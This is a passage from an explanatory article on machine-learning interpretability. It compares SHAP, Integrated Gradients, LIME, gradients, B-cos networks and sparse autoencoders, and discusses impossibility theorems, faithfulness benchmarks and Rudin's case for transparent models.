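All three results are correct. The gradient shows that the output would rise with *x*<sub>2</sub> but not with *x*<sub>1</sub>. Integrated Gradients has no change in output to divide between the inputs, because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input. SHAP gives *x*<sub>1</sub> a positive score because, while *x*<sub>2</sub> is unknown, learning that *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 makes an output of 1 more likely. But it would be wrong to conclude from the SHAP score that *x*<sub>1</sub> affects the output here.

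*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting for how much agreement matters. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. For example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each input of AND a score of 3/8 at (1, 1) if we average Integrated Gradients over the four possible baselines, but both also give those scores to the additive function.

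### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this problem. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of one function per input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

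Consider two models with a single input, a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1:

- Model A is *F*(*x*) = *x*.
- Model B rises from 0 to 1.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls with a slope of −1.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both. But a small increase in *x* raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A loan applicant who sees only the score can't tell whether a higher *x* would help or hurt.

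The theorem says that this happens for any two behaviours near the input. A user who relies on the score has some chance of recognising the first behaviour and some chance of recognising the second. In the worst case these two chances add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The conditions are as follows:

- The inputs are continuous. The example with two bits therefore falls outside the theorem as stated, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete inputs with more than a few values.
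- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user cares about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviours, but linear models don't.

Models A and B each have one input, so they are also additive models. An EBM's contribution for one patient has the same limitation as a SHAP score, but the EBM also includes the whole curve, which shows whether risk is rising or falling at that patient's value.

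Bilodeau and colleagues examine in two ways whether a worst-case theorem matters for the networks that training produces. They prove that for the simple models *ax*<sup>n</sup> − *x*, with *a* drawn from a bell curve and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score is wrong between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of several real datasets and checked what happened when they changed one feature by up to 10 percent of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images, which were a harsh test because each feature was a single pixel.

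*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) claims an even broader failure, that scores for single inputs can't represent very simple functions with just one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For AND, the pair would get one score, which avoids an arbitrary split but no longer describes either input alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what we want to know and then running the model to find out. For example, to learn whether an X-ray model relies on a hospital's watermark, we can vary the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. This is reliable for the changes we test, but changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. If a model computes AND and both inputs are 0, changing either one leaves the output at 0, while changing both raises it to 1. Testing combinations takes many more runs, since 46 inputs have 1,035 pairs.

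### What faithfulness benchmarks measure

Two common measures for text models come from a 2020 benchmark called ERASER. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the predicted class's probability when we mask the words with the highest scores, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only those words, so lower is better.

Both measures use only the ranking of the words, so an explanation can score well even if it gets the size of every effect wrong. A good result therefore doesn't show that the explanation's scores predict how much the model's output will change. Masking can also produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that none of the experiments they could think of separated the effects of unnatural inputs, a faulty model and a faulty explanation method. They turned to axioms instead, but satisfying axioms doesn't guarantee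 accurate predictions either.

*B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) added a test without masking. The test joins texts from different classes, such as a sports story and a business story, and measures what share of the positive scores for each class falls on the text from that class. This avoids the unnatural gaps that masking leaves, but the joined text is also unusual.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, September 2026) used a language model to rate explanations from the viewpoint of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.69. Faithfulness is one of the eight qualities it rates, but it is given only the explanation, the prediction and some background information, and can't run the original model to check. A clear SHAP chart of one of Slack and colleagues' biased models could therefore get a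 high rating. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present the ratings as measures of how people perceive explanations, which is a more defensible use than testing faithfulness.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

Cynthia Rudin's 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* became the standard reference for the case against post-hoc explanation. In Slack and colleagues' summary, she argues that these explanations aren't necessarily faithful to the model, and that they present correlations instead of information about the original computation. She proposes using interpretable models from the start.

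A dilemma supports her view. If an explanation matches the model on 90 percent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and nobody knows which cases those are. If it matches on every case, it could replace the model. Either way, there seems to be little reason to keep the black box.

One reply is that some tasks need deep networks. Gao and colleagues write that simple transparent models, such as additive ones, were insufficient for complex language tasks. They believe newer designs can be both readable and competitive in performance, citing Rudin in support. So far the evidence for language models is mixed, since Guide Labs' model lost a lot of performance without its residual. On tabular data, where Rudin's argument is strongest, additive models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones. A hospital that can use an EBM to predict pneumonia risk has little reason to use a neural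 network and explain it afterwards, but no available additive model can summarise doctors' notes.

A second reply is that an explanation can be useful without describing the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset that wouldn't hold elsewhere.

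LIME didn't need to be exact for this purpose, because it only had to suggest a suspect that the researchers could confirm by searching the data. The dilemma is much less of a problem here, since a false lead takes only a few minutes to check. It remains serious when someone uses an explanation to justify a bail decision, or treats a clean explanation as proof that a model doesn't discriminate.

### Between reading and explaining

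Some explanations come directly from the model's own arithmetic. A ReLU network is exactly linear in a region around almost every input:

*f*(*x*) = *W*(*x*)*x* + *b*(*x*)

The weights *W*(*x*) and the bias *b*(*x*) stay the same until some ReLU switches on or off. For example, ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1) computes AND on bits. Near (1, 1) it equals *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1, so both weights are 1 and the bias is −1. Unlike a LIME explanation, this formula is exact, but it holds only while *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> is above 1. The explanation also needs the bias, because the output at (1, 1) is 1 and the weights alone would give 2.

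In large networks, these weights are usually too noisy to read. B-cos networks, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2022, use a different calculation to make them clearer. Each unit has a weight vector *ŵ* of length 1 and computes

B-cos(*x*; *ŵ*) = (*ŵ*·*x*) × |cos(*x*, *ŵ*)|<sup>B−1</sup>

The cosine ranges from −1, when *x* and *ŵ* point in opposite directions, to 1, when they point in the same direction. If *B* is greater than 1, a unit can respond strongly only when its weights line up with the input, so training pushes the weights towards patterns that matter for the task. The network has no biases, so its layers together reduce to *W*(*x*)*x*, and the contributions of the inputs add up exactly to the output.

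Wang and colleagues converted the language model BERT to this design with *B* = 1.5. Accuracy fell by about 1 point or less on classifying news and detecting hate speech, and by 4.2 points on film reviews. The table gives comprehensiveness scores, where higher is better.

| Explanation | News | Film reviews | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method on ordinary BERT | 52.2 | 58.3 | 44.9 |
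| Best post-hoc method on B-cos BERT | 58.0 | 70.1 | 44.9 |
| B-cos BERT's own weights | 64.2 | 75.3 | 59.7 |

The comparison within B-cos BERT is fairer, because different models can react differently to missing words. The model's own weights still did better there, by 5 to 15 points. On the test with joined texts, however, Shapley values for ordinary BERT scored slightly higher on film reviews (71.3 compared with 70.3).

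An exact B-cos sum may still fail to predict how the output changes when the input changes, because the weights *W*(*x*) change too. Take one unit with *B* = 2, *ŵ* = (1, 0) and *x* = (3, 4). Then *ŵ*·*x* is 3 and the cosine is 3/5, so the output is 1.8. The sum assigns all of this to the first input and nothing to the second. Yet setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output by 1.2, to 3.

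Making a model more readable can also make it more biased. With *B* = 2.5, the hate speech detector flagged 74 percent of posts containing the word "black", compared with 53 percent for ordinary BERT. Only 49 percent of those posts were labelled as hateful. Wang and colleagues note that clearer explanations make such a bias easier to spot.

Sparse autoencoders count as post-hoc in Gao and colleagues' classification, but they describe a network's internals, which LIME and SHAP don't. Adding an autoencoder's error back to its features recovers the original representation exactly, as adding the residual does in Steerling-8B. The important difference is that Steerling-8B learned its concepts and predictions together, so training could make the model rely on the concepts, whereas an autoencoder is fitted to whatever the network already contains.

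A transparent model therefore differs from a post-hoc explanation more in which changes it can predict than in when the description was written. For an additive model with independent inputs and no pair terms, SHAP gives each input the height of its curve at the input's current value, minus the curve's average. That score is correct, but it describes only one point on the curve, and the whole curve is needed to predict the effect of any change to that input.

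| Method | What it describes | What it guarantees | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model without pair terms | The whole function, as one curve per input | The exact effect of changing any one input | It can't represent interactions, and correlated inputs make the curves hard to separate |
| LIME | The model's behaviour near one input | The best linear fit to the samples it used | The result depends on *σ*, and the samples can be unrealistic |
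| SHAP | One prediction compared with an average | Scores that add up to the difference | Different functions can get the same scores |
| Gradient saliency | The slope at one input | The effect of a very small change | It misses effects in flat regions and of larger changes |
| Integrated Gradients | One prediction compared with a baseline | Scores that add up to the difference | The result depends on the baseline and can hide the local direction of change |
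| B-cos network | One prediction, through all layers | Contributions that add up to the output, with no bias left over | The weights change when the input does |
| Sparse autoencoder | The representation at one layer | An exact sum only if we add the error back | Features vary with the seed, and rare information can go missing |
| Steerling-8B's concept layer | The last step, from concepts to logits | The exact effect on logits of deleting a concept there | Labels can be wrong, and the earlier layers stay opaque |
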